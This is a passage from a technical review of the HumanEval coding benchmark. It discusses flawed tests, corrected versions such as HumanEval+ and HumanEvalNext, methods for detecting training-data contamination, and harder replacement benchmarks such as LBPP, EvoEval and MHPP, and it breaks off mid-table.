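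Even HumanEval/132, which asks whether a string of square brackets contains a valid subsequence with a nested pair, is not clearly unfair. The models' code followed the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance, and returned `True` as soon as it found a pair inside another opening bracket. This is wrong for `[[]`, where the outer bracket never closes. Sharifloo and colleagues attribute this failure to the models and found ambiguous tasks mainly in another benchmark, BigCodeBench. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) criticises HumanEval and MBPP for wrong tests and ambiguous descriptions, but the faulty test it prints comes from MBPP.

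### Whether HumanEval+ is too strict

Adding tests can make vague docstrings a bigger problem. If a docstring doesn't mention zero, negative numbers or empty lists, a test that uses them may fail a solution for a choice the docstring left open. The contracts reduce this risk by removing invalid inputs, but Liu and colleagues had to judge which inputs were valid. For the unusual inputs that remain, the output of their rewritten reference solution is treated as the right answer.

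HumanEval+ also has a different time limit from HumanEval. According to Liu and colleagues, HumanEval's default is three seconds for all of a problem's tests together. HumanEval+ allows each test 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer. A program that returns the right outputs too slowly fails, and the results table in Liu and colleagues' paper doesn't separate these failures from wrong answers.

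Time limits like these can determine whether a slow program passes. In Thureck and colleagues' runs, 24 of GPT-4o's 40 programs for HumanEval/129 took between 1.8 and 17.4 seconds to test. A correct program that needed ten seconds would fail under the original default limit but could pass under Koohestani and colleagues' limit of 15 seconds per function call.

Manual checks have found fewer hidden errors than EvalPlus did. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) collected 557 incorrect programs by six models, 19 of which had passed all of HumanEval's tests. One of the 19, by GPT-3.5, didn't handle an input of zero. If each model wrote one program per problem, about 446 programs passed the tests and the manual check rejected 4% of them. HumanEval+ rejected 14% of GPT-4's passing programs and 13% of ChatGPT's. Most of the difference may be because people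 overlook subtle bugs when they read code. But a reader may also accept some programs that HumanEval+ rejects because they are only slow or handle an unspecified case differently.

In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), Jia, Morris and colleagues tested whether clearer docstrings reduce failures on HumanEval+. Their tool, SpecFix, has a model write 20 programs for a docstring, groups the ones that behave alike, and runs them on the docstring's own examples. If the programs' outputs differ from each other or from the examples, the model revises the wording to favour a program that satisfies the examples. SpecFix doesn't use the hidden tests.

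| Model | Docstrings changed | pass@1 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.1% | 87.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20.7% | 84.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 82.0% | 87.6% |

One docstring asks for a program that swaps the case of all letters and replaces the vowels. DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of only the consonants in 90% of its samples, although an example showed that the vowels should change case too. After SpecFix added the word "Additionally" between the two instructions, all the samples were correct.

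The gains of 3.4 to 5.6 points don't measure ambiguity alone, because running programs on the examples also exposes ordinary mistakes, and the revised wording can then steer the model away from them. If the docstrings themselves were the problem, a version repaired by one model should help the others too. On the HumanEval+ problems, this happened in four of the six pairings, but DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse with docstrings repaired by either of the other models. GPT-4o also changed about twice as many docstrings as the others, so what counts as unclear depends partly on the model.

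### Later corrected versions

Koohestani and colleagues argue that HumanEval+ still contains flaws from the original, so they reviewed all 164 original problems by hand and produced a new version, HumanEvalNext. They describe the flaws by type but don't list the affected problems. The work took more than 100 hours, and an independent reviewer spent another 16 checking it. The team corrected references and spelling, made descriptions agree with the solutions, and stated the data types for every function, which the original does only for its first 30 problems. They also raised the number of asserts from 1,325 to 2,551 and left only two problems with fewer than five.

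Ten open models did much worse on the new version. The table gives their average pass@1, including on another version that Koohestani and colleagues had an AI agent revise.

| Version | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| HumanEval | 70.0% |
| HumanEval+ | 58.7% |
| HumanEvalNext | 38.8% |
| HumanEvalNext-Agentic | 21.6% |

Koohestani and colleagues also made HumanEvalNext harder than HumanEval on purpose, by changing some problems and adding edge cases, so the 31-point fall in scores doesn't measure how many wrong programs the original tests had accepted. Such choices can affect scores considerably. Models scored another 17 points lower on the agent's version, although two reviewers who compared it with the manual version problem by problem slightly preferred it on average.

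CodeQwen1.5-7B also distorts the averages. It fell from 87.2% on HumanEval to 45.7% on HumanEval+ and 11.0% on HumanEvalNext. Without it, the average fall from HumanEval to HumanEvalNext is 26 points. Koohestani and colleagues suggest that such sharp falls may be due to leaked benchmark data. A leak could explain a low score on changed problems, but HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval, so a model that had memorised correct solutions would pass both sets of tests. An inconsistency in how the researchers ran this model seems more likely, since no other model lost more than 17.4 points on HumanEval+.

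Newer benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI's *separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger software engineering tasks, are broken. The causes include tests that are too strict or cover too little, and prompts that omit requirements.

### Speed and security

Even a perfect set of input-output tests would miss much of what makes code good, such as speed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of code quality, cites results from EffiBench, a benchmark of running time. GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long as the human-written solutions. A program that much slower than its reference solution would still be within HumanEval+'s time limit, which is four times the reference's running time.

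Kadam also cites BaxBench, which tests the server side of web applications for both correctness and security. Attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly. HumanEval has no security tests, and a short function that only turns inputs into outputs gives a model few chances to make security mistakes.

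## Searches for HumanEval in training data

A model can pass even perfect tests by recalling a solution it saw in training. HumanEval's problems were written by hand, which prevented this only until OpenAI published them in 2021. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched public GitHub repositories for the prompts and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset.

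Because HumanEval's problems were written by hand, some researchers still assume that they are absent from training data. For *LNE-Blocking* (2025), Hou, Jiao and colleagues needed models that had never seen HumanEval, and they assumed that Llama 3.1 was one. But Meta had already reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its training data overlapped with HumanEval so heavily that it could not estimate the effect on the score.

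### How the problems reach a model

Matton and colleagues describe three routes: direct copies, synthetic training data, and the choice of model versions by their HumanEval scores.

Any large collection of code from GitHub will include copies of HumanEval. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups as sources of leaked problems, along with developers who deliberately add benchmark problems to training data. Testing a model can leak the problems too, because running HumanEval through a company's API sends the company all 164 prompts, which may enter later training data if the company trains on user traffic. Matton and colleagues gave one commercial system a HumanEval prompt that they had cut until the task was ambiguous, and it still produced the exact reference solution.

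Synthetic data consists of problems and solutions that another model wrote. One popular set, evol-instruct, has about 110,000 prompts, and most HumanEval prompts have a close counterpart in it. Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere added this set when fine-tuning (further training) a version of the company's Command R model. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, though they don't specify whether these are relative gains. Its score on LBPP, a set of new problems they had commissioned, did not change. The model that wrote the synthetic prompts may have reproduced HumanEval problems from memory. Or, because there are only so many short, self-contained programming exercises, a set this large may cover most of them.

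If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on HumanEval, the published score is partly luck, and the choice leaves no trace in the training data. Given the spread Madaan and colleagues measured between models that differed only in their random starting values, the best of ten would on average score about 1.7 points above the group's mean. Matton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. They have no direct evidence of how often developers choose versions this way.

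### What each search method misses

Exact matching looks for word-for-word copies of the benchmark's text, so it can miss a copy with one renamed variable. N-gram overlap looks for shared runs of a fixed number of tokens. It can find a copy that has changes elsewhere in the text, but it misses a problem that someone has reworded throughout. It can also flag texts that only look alike. Matton and colleagues give the example of "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb", which differ by one word but need completely different programs.

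Embedding searches compare texts by meaning. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the search flags pairs whose numbers are close. A low similarity threshold flags unrelated exercises, while a high one misses reworded copies. The most expensive method asks a strong language model whether two items are the same problem. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) limits the cost by using embeddings to find the closest training items for each benchmark problem and giving only those to GPT-4. This approach misses any copy that the embedding search ranks too low.

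Yang and colleagues tested these methods on 100 matching pairs and 100 random pairs. Each matching pair consisted of a HumanEval problem and a copy or rewritten version of it. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged pairs that match with the share of matching pairs that the method flags. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Exact copies | Rewritten in Python | Translated into C | Translated into JavaScript |
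|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from CodeLlama | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Embeddings from a BERT model | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embeddings plus GPT-4 as judge | 1 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The zeros for n-gram overlap result partly from the rewriting procedure, which rejected any version that such a search could detect. The test was also easy for the judge, because the two items in a random pair rarely resemble each other. In real training data, the judge has to classify similar exercises as the same problem or different ones, and researchers have no agreed rule for that.

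Whether a search finds HumanEval in a dataset can depend on the method. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched ten public fine-tuning datasets for HumanEval and other benchmarks while building a cybersecurity model at Cisco. Exact matching found no HumanEval problems in any of them, and neither did n-gram overlap, which required more than half of a problem's tokens to match a training text. The other two methods flagged the following shares of HumanEval problems in some of the same datasets.

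| Dataset | Embedding similarity | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 100% | 46.3% |
| Tülu 2 | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| WizardLM | 71.3% | 3.0% |
| Alpaca | 58.5% | 12.8% |
| OpenOrca | 30.5% | 4.9% |
| Nemotron chat data | 4.3% | 1.2% |

For Tülu 3, the number of contaminated problems is 0 by exact matching, 76 by the judge and 164 by embedding search. The embedding figure is almost certainly too high. At a similarity just above 0.75, the search paired a question about comparing strings in a security check with one about two comparison operators in JavaScript. The judge's figure could be too low, because Weerawardhena and colleagues describe giving it only a subset of the close matches. A developer's statement that it found no HumanEval problems in its data is weak evidence that there are none unless the developer names the method, and almost no evidence if the method was exact matching.

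### Reworded problems and what they can do to a score

Yang and colleagues used their judge to look for HumanEval in datasets that developers were using in 2023.

| Dataset | HumanEval problems with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder data (2.4 GB sample) | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeExercise-Python | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | 21 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | 14 | 8.5% |
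| Evol-Instruct-Code | 13 | 7.9% |
| Rosetta Code | 4 | 2.4% |

"Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples" reports in its abstract that 8–18% of HumanEval overlaps with datasets such as RedPajama and StarCoder's. The top of that range comes from The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code. Three of the datasets were only sampled, so the full data may contain more matches.

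The published examples of overlap are not obviously copies, and both are exercises that any introductory programming course might set. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. CodeAlpaca, which an OpenAI model generated, has the same task with a different function name and a loop in place of HumanEval's one-line solution. The match in RedPajama is a function that converts a number to another base. It is recursive and handles bases up to 16, while the HumanEval problem covers only bases below 10.

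Near-copies of HumanEval problems, whatever their origin, can raise a model's score if it trains on them heavily enough. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems and solutions with new names, coding styles and implementations, and also translated them into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. They then fine-tuned two sizes of CodeLlama, Meta's open code model, on these versions and tested the models on the original HumanEval.

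| Training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Rewritten in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Translated into C only | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translated into all five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| The original problems | 100% | 100% |

The larger model went from solving about 59 problems to solving 133, although an n-gram overlap check would not have flagged its training data. Its score of 81.1% was well above the 67.0% that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023, but below the 88.4% that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-4 later that year.

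Adding training data that consists entirely of disguised test problems is close to a worst case, since they would be a tiny fraction of ordinary training data. Hou and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained for 20 passes on the original HumanEval problems, diluted with StarCoder data at a ratio of 1 to 1,000. CodeLlama 7B's score started at 31.1%, then averaged 44.7% over the first third of the passes and 87.0% over the last third. Dilution alone therefore doesn't prevent memorisation if the model sees the problems repeatedly. This matters for HumanEval because there are many copies of it on GitHub.

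Hou and colleagues also tried to recover the original score from a contaminated model. A model that has memorised an answer is unusually certain of each token, so their method measures this certainty and blocks the most likely token at up to four positions at the start of the answer. This forces the model to begin differently and work out the rest. With Llama 3.1 8B, heavy training on HumanEval had raised the score from 34.8% to 93.6%, and blocking brought it down to 30.5%. Blocking also lowered the original model's score, from 34.8% to 29.3%. A large drop is therefore a sign of memorisation, but a drop of a few points could be caused by the blocking itself.

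### Whether matched problems are simply easier

These experiments show the possible effects of contamination but don't measure its effect on the scores of released models. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) looked for that effect in models with public training data. For each problem, they first slid a window through the training data and kept the 500 passages that needed the fewest character edits to become the reference solution. They then compared these passages with the solution using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student code that compares program structure and ignores names and spacing. They gave each passage the higher of its two similarity scores and counted a problem as seen if any passage scored 100.

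By this standard, 31 of the 164 solutions were in the Python part of The Stack, which was training data for the model StarCoderBase. Removing those 31 problems lowered StarCoderBase's score from 30.5% to 22.6%. It solved 20 of the 31 (65%) and 30 of the other 133 (23%).

A model may do better on problems whose solutions appear in its training data because it has seen the solutions, or because solutions that turn up in other people's code belong to easier problems. The matches that Riddell and colleagues list include `return x + y`, `return len(string)` and `return string.swapcase()`. They acknowledge that some other matches are false positives. For example, their search matched `abs(a % 10) * abs(b % 10)`, which multiplies two final digits, with `abs(fa - f0) < abs(fb - f0)`, which compares two distances.

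The paper's search of the Pile, a text collection from 2020, is a good test of the easier-problem explanation. It found 20 of the HumanEval solutions there. HumanEval did not exist until 2021, so none of these can be leaks from the benchmark, but two models trained on the Pile still show the same pattern.

| Model | Training data | Score on all problems | Score on matched problems | Score after removing them |
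|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | The Stack | 30.5% | 65% | 22.6% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | The Pile | 14.6% | 60% | 8.3% |
| Pythia 12B | The Pile | 9.8% | 50% | 4.2% |

Removing the matched problems lowers the score proportionally more for both Pile models than for StarCoderBase. We should expect a drop even without a leak, because short common functions recur in code unrelated to the benchmark and models are good at them, whether because they are easy or because the models have seen so many. Programmers would want a model to learn common functions from ordinary code, and doing so isn't cheating.

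Leaked copies could still have raised StarCoderBase's score. Of its 31 matched problems, 16 also had a match in the Pile, which leaves 15 found only in The Stack. Riddell and colleagues don't report a score for these 15, but their other figures imply that the model solved between four and eight of them, or 27% to 53%. That is about 4 to 30 percentage points above the 23% it solved among unmatched problems, and 15 problems are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

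A proper control would be to train the same model twice, with and without the matching documents, and compare the two on the same problems. A simpler one is to test a model that never saw the matches on those problems. This works for MBPP, where 104 of the 500 test problems had a match in The Stack and only two of those also had one in the Pile. StarCoderBase, which trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which trained on the Pile but not The Stack, solved 11.5% of the same 104, compared with 19.6% of all the problems. The matched problems were evidently not easier, so exposure did help StarCoderBase on MBPP. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between exposure and performance is independent of difficulty. Their data support this for MBPP but not for HumanEval.

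Seeing a solution in training doesn't guarantee that a model will solve the problem either. StarCoderBase failed some MBPP problems whose solutions appeared ten or more times in its training data, including one where the matching function had the same name as the function in the problem.

### What developers have reported

OpenAI disclosed in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that 25% of HumanEval overlapped with GPT-4's training data. It looked for shared 50-character strings, a method that catches copies but not reworded problems. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the full set and 65.6% on the problems without overlap, which implies a score of about 71% on the roughly 41 overlapping problems. OpenAI concluded from its exam results that contamination made little difference overall. On HumanEval, the gap between the two groups is about 6 points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 16 points, so the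 comparison could have missed a substantial effect.

Meta had a similar result for an earlier model. In *Llama 2* (2023), it compared scores on problems with more and less overlap and found a benefit only for HellaSwag and MMLU. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), a review of such disclosures, lists HumanEval among the datasets with no gain. However, Meta counted a dataset as affected only if the scores on four differently defined subsets all differed from the expected value by more than two standard errors. Because HumanEval has only 164 problems to divide up, only a large effect could have met this rule. The review also lists a case study from Google's Gemini 1.5 report, in which contamination with all of HumanEval raised the score by 14.6 points.

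For Llama 3, Meta flagged problems by the 8-token runs they shared with the training data. HumanEval's contamination scores were so high, even with stricter thresholds, that Meta had no usable clean group for comparison and concluded that the benchmark may need other detection methods. The Cisco team also used runs of eight tokens but found no matches. The results may differ because Meta searched a far larger collection, where eight consecutive tokens from a short Python function will probably occur somewhere. The Cisco team also required a much longer overlap with a single passage.

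Developers have recently put more effort into removing HumanEval problems from training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a search that starts from shared 8-token runs, extends each match as far as possible, and gives more weight to rare phrases. The search found 353 matches with HumanEval+ in 341 documents, which the team deleted. A JavaScript translation of HumanEval had 1,144 matches, over three times as many as the Python original.

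The 353 matches come to about two per problem, far fewer than the 43 or more copies of each prompt on GitHub. Earlier filtering of the public datasets the team used may explain the difference. The count also leaves out some fine-tuning data, which had the highest overall rate of benchmark matches and which the team had not finished cleaning. The team notes that its search doesn't find paraphrased or translated problems. The team found the JavaScript versions only because it also searched for a published translation. Outsiders can't run such searches when a model's training data is private.

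### Scores on newer problems

Researchers don't need to search a model's training data for problems that were written after the model was trained. Matton and colleagues built LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems) for this reason. Annotators with programming contest experience wrote 161 problems in HumanEval's style. They could not find these problems on the web, and a strong Cohere model could not solve them. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposed problems as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. The table shows four of the 28 models in the 2024 comparison.

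| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 34% | 8 | 14 |

Scores fell by up to 43 points from HumanEval to LBPP, but the annotators made LBPP's problems hard on purpose, so the falls don't measure contamination. The changes in rank are more informative. Mistral Large was 4 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, which is within the noise, and 14 points behind on LBPP, which is about 2.6 standard errors even if the two models' scores are treated as independent. But some reversals this large will occur by chance among 28 models, and harder problems can reorder models that have never seen either set. Across all 28, scores on the two benchmarks correlated strongly.

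*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) used publication dates instead. It collected 612 problems published between May 2023 and August 2024 on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and compared each model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. On LeetCode problems, the base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter code model fell from about 60% for May 2023 to about zero for September. GPT-4o's score dropped after November 2023, its official cutoff. Different models' scores dropped at different times, each close to the model's own cutoff or release, which harder LeetCode problems wouldn't explain.

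The drops appeared on LeetCode but not on AtCoder, where scores stayed fairly steady. Several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo, showed no clear drop. Contamination therefore depends on the source and the model, and we can't assume the effect is the same size on HumanEval. Nobody can repeat the test on HumanEval, because OpenAI published all its problems at once and every recent model's training data was collected after that date. The LeetCode drops are still evidence that public programming problems get into training data and can raise scores considerably, so the same is plausible for HumanEval, which has many public copies.

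Jain and colleagues also compared scores on HumanEval+ with scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems from September 2023 onwards. The correlation was 0.72. Base models and closed commercial models scored about the same on both sets, but many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+ and much worse on the newer problems. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter instruction model, for example, scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the LiveCodeBench problems. On HumanEval+ it ranked above Cohere's Command R+, which is roughly 100 times its size.

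Jain and colleagues interpret this gap as possible overfitting to HumanEval. The base models did not show it, so it probably comes from the fine-tuning data rather than the large code collections that models train on first. This fits the Command R experiment, in which synthetic data raised the HumanEval score and left LBPP unchanged. Fine-tuning data could have this effect without containing HumanEval's problems, because thousands of exercises that ask for a short function from a short description would give a model practice at what HumanEval tests and less practice at reading a contest problem. Whether the data contained the problems themselves or only similar exercises, the HumanEval scores of these open models from 2023 and 2024 overstate how well they would do on other easy programming problems.

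## Experiments with altered and harder problems

Several teams have kept HumanEval's format but changed its problems to see whether scores fall, since a model can't recall the solution to an unpublished problem. A lower score may mean that the model had memorised the original problems. It may also mean that the new problems are harder or that the rewriting introduced mistakes.

### Chains of string operations

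In an early experiment with harder problems, Chen and colleagues tested Codex in 2021 on chains of string operations. They used 13 operations, each with one line of English and one line of Python. They joined several of the English lines to make a docstring and the matching lines of code to make its reference solution. Each extra operation in the chain cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three.

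Anyone with a fixed chance of error at each step would show an exponential decline, but Codex's was notably steep, implying that it got each further step right only a third to a half of the time.

Memorisation has little effect here, because 13 operations make 154,440 different chains of five even without repeats. The reference code for "remove every third character from the string" wrongly deletes the first, fourth and seventh characters instead of the third, sixth and ninth, so a program that follows the usual reading would fail. But this is one operation in 13, and even if every chain that included it failed, each added step would lower the pass rate by only about a tenth. The rest of the decline must come from the difficulty of combining steps.

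Codex also made mistakes in handling variables. One prompt asked it to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of `x`, `y`, `z` and `w`. Codex did not subtract 4 from `w` and returned only the product of `z` and `w`.

### Small changes to the original problems

Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, introduced EvoEval, a set of 828 problems that GPT-4 made by rewriting those in HumanEval. They tested 51 models on it with greedy decoding.

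The mildest rewrites made all 164 docstrings either wordier or more concise and kept the original tests. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, scored 3.4% lower on the wordy versions and 4.0% lower on the concise ones (relative drops). Base models, which lack that training, scored 0.5% and 2.1% higher. Badly rewritten docstrings should have lowered both groups' scores, so the contrast suggests that some instruction-tuned models had adapted to HumanEval's exact wording. The effect is small, since a 4% drop is about five problems for a model that solves 120.

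Another 100 problems, called Subtle, change one detail, for example by inverting a requirement or replacing a constant. In HumanEval/3, a bank account starts at zero, and the function must detect whether a series of deposits and withdrawals ever takes the balance below zero. In the altered version, `below_one`, the account "starts with one balance" and the function must detect a balance below one. GPT-4 changed the threshold to one but still started the balance at zero. Given a deposit of 2 and a withdrawal of 2, the balance should go from 1 to 3 and back to 1, so the answer is `False`. GPT-4's program ends at 0 and returns `True`.

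This looks like a memorised solution with one number changed, but a model that had never seen HumanEval/3 could have made the same mistake. The phrase "starts with one balance" is poor English for a starting balance of 1, and GPT-4's program gives the right answer on both of the docstring's examples.

Across all the models, scores on Subtle were 24.0% lower in relative terms than on the same 100 problems before the change. Compared with the full HumanEval, the drop was only 5.0%, because the 100 chosen problems were easier than average. The comparison on the same problems is fairer, and it is the best evidence in EvoEval that HumanEval scores depend on familiarity with the problems. It isn't conclusive, because the instructions also let GPT-4 add a requirement, which can make a problem harder.

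### EvoEval's harder problems

Four more sets of 100 problems change the task further. Difficult adds constraints or reasoning steps, Creative sets the task in an unusual story, Combine merges two problems, and Tool use supplies helper functions for a more complex task.

| Model | HumanEval | Subtle | Difficult | Creative | Combine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3% | 76% | 52% | 66% | 53% | 68% |
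| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5% | 82% | 50% | 61% | 45% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.3% | 81% | 50% | 53% | 42% | 69% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 73.8% | 66% | 48% | 48% | 20% | 64% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 70.7% | 63% | 22% | 35% | 25% | 58% |
| Average relative drop, 51 models | – | 5.0% | 58.7% | 50.2% | 78.1% | 4.9% |

The five averages in the last row give the paper's headline figure, a drop of 39.4%. Nearly all of the drop comes from Difficult, Creative and Combine, whose longer and more complex tasks would lower scores even without memorisation.

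The differences between models are more useful. WizardCoder and Phind-CodeLlama were 3 points apart on HumanEval but 26 points apart on Difficult, a gap of about four standard errors. However, Xia and colleagues point out that WizardCoder's training data was made by a similar process of making problems progressively harder, so its lead may reflect training on this kind of rewrite.

To check the rewrites, GPT-4 solved each new problem twice, before and after adding worked examples to the docstring. If the two solutions gave different outputs, GPT-4 reworded the problem and tried again. The researchers then read every problem and reference solution, and added more tests. The manual check matters because GPT-4 can misread a problem the same way twice. The procedure may also favour GPT-4, because GPT-4 revised the wording until its own solutions agreed.

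Two further experiments come closer to separating difficulty from memorisation. The first joined pairs of HumanEval problems by making the output of one the input of the next, as in Codex's chains, without adding logic. GPT-4 solved 75% of the 1,018 joined pairs whose parts it had already solved separately, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 47% of the 863 it had. Combining steps was still a weakness in 2024, though a much smaller one for GPT-4 than for Codex.

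The second experiment split each of 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller ones, which should be easier. GPT-4 solved 47 of the originals, but it solved both halves of only 37 of those. Xia and colleagues suggest that models may be recalling whole solutions that they can't break into parts. But solving both halves requires two correct answers. When each half is scored separately, GPT-4 solved 87% of the halves and 94% of the originals, while Claude 3 Opus solved 80% and 78%, and GPT-4 Turbo 81% and 78%. Two of the three models did slightly better on the halves, so the experiment is weak evidence of memorisation.

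### Problems that reuse their own solution

*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) pairs each HumanEval problem with a harder one whose solution uses the first function. The first task might be to count the vowels in a word, and the second to sort a list of words by their vowel counts. The model has to write both functions.

DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the new problems along with draft solutions and test inputs. In the first round of checks, only 64.0% of the draft solutions worked, which means about 59 of the 164 were faulty. A benchmark written by a model of that time without human checks would therefore have been unreliable. After the researchers corrected the drafts by hand, 98.8% worked in the second round and all of them in the third.

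| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval Pro | HumanEval Pro, with one solved example |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6% | 76.2% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, instruction-tuned | 92.7% | 70.1% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, base | 65.9% | 61.6% | 67.1% |

The paper's abstract gives o1-mini's HumanEval score as 96.2% instead of 97.6%. Either way, the model lost at least 20 points, and it regained 8.6 of them when the prompt included one solved example. A single example can't teach a model to program, so part of the loss must have come from the unfamiliar format. The errors fit this explanation. GPT-4o failed 41 problems, and its program crashed on about 13 of them instead of giving a wrong answer. Across the models, crashes often happened because the program used a function or variable it hadn't defined.

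Yu and colleagues report that instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score by 26.8 points on HumanEval but by only 8.5 on HumanEval Pro. The difference would make sense if the tuning data mostly contained short exercises like HumanEval's, as Jain and colleagues' comparison with LiveCodeBench also suggested.

But the base model's HumanEval score probably understates its ability. With one solved example, the model scored slightly higher on HumanEval Pro than it had on HumanEval, even though each HumanEval Pro problem contains a HumanEval problem. The 26.8-point gain therefore probably overstates what tuning added. When both models had a solved example, the tuned model scored 13.4 points higher on HumanEval Pro.

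### MHPP's 210 new problems

Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems for *MHPP* instead of altering old ones. They criticised HumanEval and MBPP for poor quality, low difficulty and a lack of granularity, since one overall score doesn't show which skills a model lacks. Their figures on quality come from MBPP, where a detection tool marked 65.4% of test problems as contaminated, and unclear or faulty problems caused 18.8% of the errors they examined.

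They criticize HumanEval's difficulty and balance. They examined the errors of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a DeepSeek model and sorted the challenges into seven kinds, plus a basic category. Basic problems made up 17.7% of HumanEval, and problems that mainly require familiarity with Python another 20.1%. The models rarely failed either kind.

MHPP, short for Mostly Hard Python Problems, has 30 problems for each of the seven challenges. GPT-4o's pass@1 on each is in brackets:

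- Redefinition: the problem invents new concepts or rules (60.1%).
- Commonsense: the solution relies on everyday knowledge, such as how objects move (58.8%).
- Codesense: the solution needs particular Python packages (58.2%).
- Distraction: a long description hides the relevant facts (52.9%).
- Complexity: the task has more than three steps (46.1%).
- Corner cases: the description leaves several boundary conditions implicit (45.4%).
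- Shortcut: a mathematical or logical insight gives a short solution (36.3%).

With 30 problems in each group, only the larger differences mean much.

Twelve annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer science wrote the MHPP problems. Reviewers searched the web for copies and ran a contamination detector, which led them to replace six problems. The tests and solutions are private, so researchers submit their models' programs and receive only a report. These precautions make memorisation unlikely to raise scores.

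GPT-4o scored 91.0% on HumanEval and 51.1% on MHPP. GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V2.5, which both scored 90.2% on HumanEval in Yu and colleagues' table, scored 45.1% and 42.0% on MHPP. Models that scored about 90% on HumanEval therefore still couldn't write many short functions. As with LBPP, the gap between the two scores doesn't measure memorisation, because MHPP's problems are deliberately hard, with descriptions averaging 168 words and solutions averaging 15 lines.

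Two of GPT-4's failures show what the harder problems test. In one, people walk to work from two towns along a road with a company at each end, and the function must count how many pairs meet. A pair meets only if one person walks from the left town to the right-hand company and the other walks from the right town to the left-hand company. In the docstring's second example, these groups have 31 and 13 people, so the answer is 403. GPT-4 also counted pairs walking away from each other, which gives 1,083. The other problem sets several conditions on a list of four numbers. GPT-4's program correctly reads the fourth number as `numbers[3]` in one line, then uses `numbers[4]`, which doesn't exist, in another.

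### Vague and incomplete docstrings

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of wording on HumanEval and on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5-mini wrote up to three altered versions of each prompt, 3,651 in all. The task in HumanEval/5, `intersperse`, is to insert a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list, and its three altered versions were as follows.

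- Vaguer wording: the function becomes `place_between`, and the number goes "between neighboring entries".
- Missing requirement: the number goes "into the input list", with no mention of where.
- Formatting noise: the text has spelling and punctuation errors.

Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, judged whether each version followed the rules for its type. It approved at least 99% of the vague and noisy versions and 89% of the HumanEval versions with a missing requirement. Three researchers checked a sample of 100 judgments and agreed with 97% of them.

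| Model and benchmark | Original | Formatting noise | Vaguer wording | Missing requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
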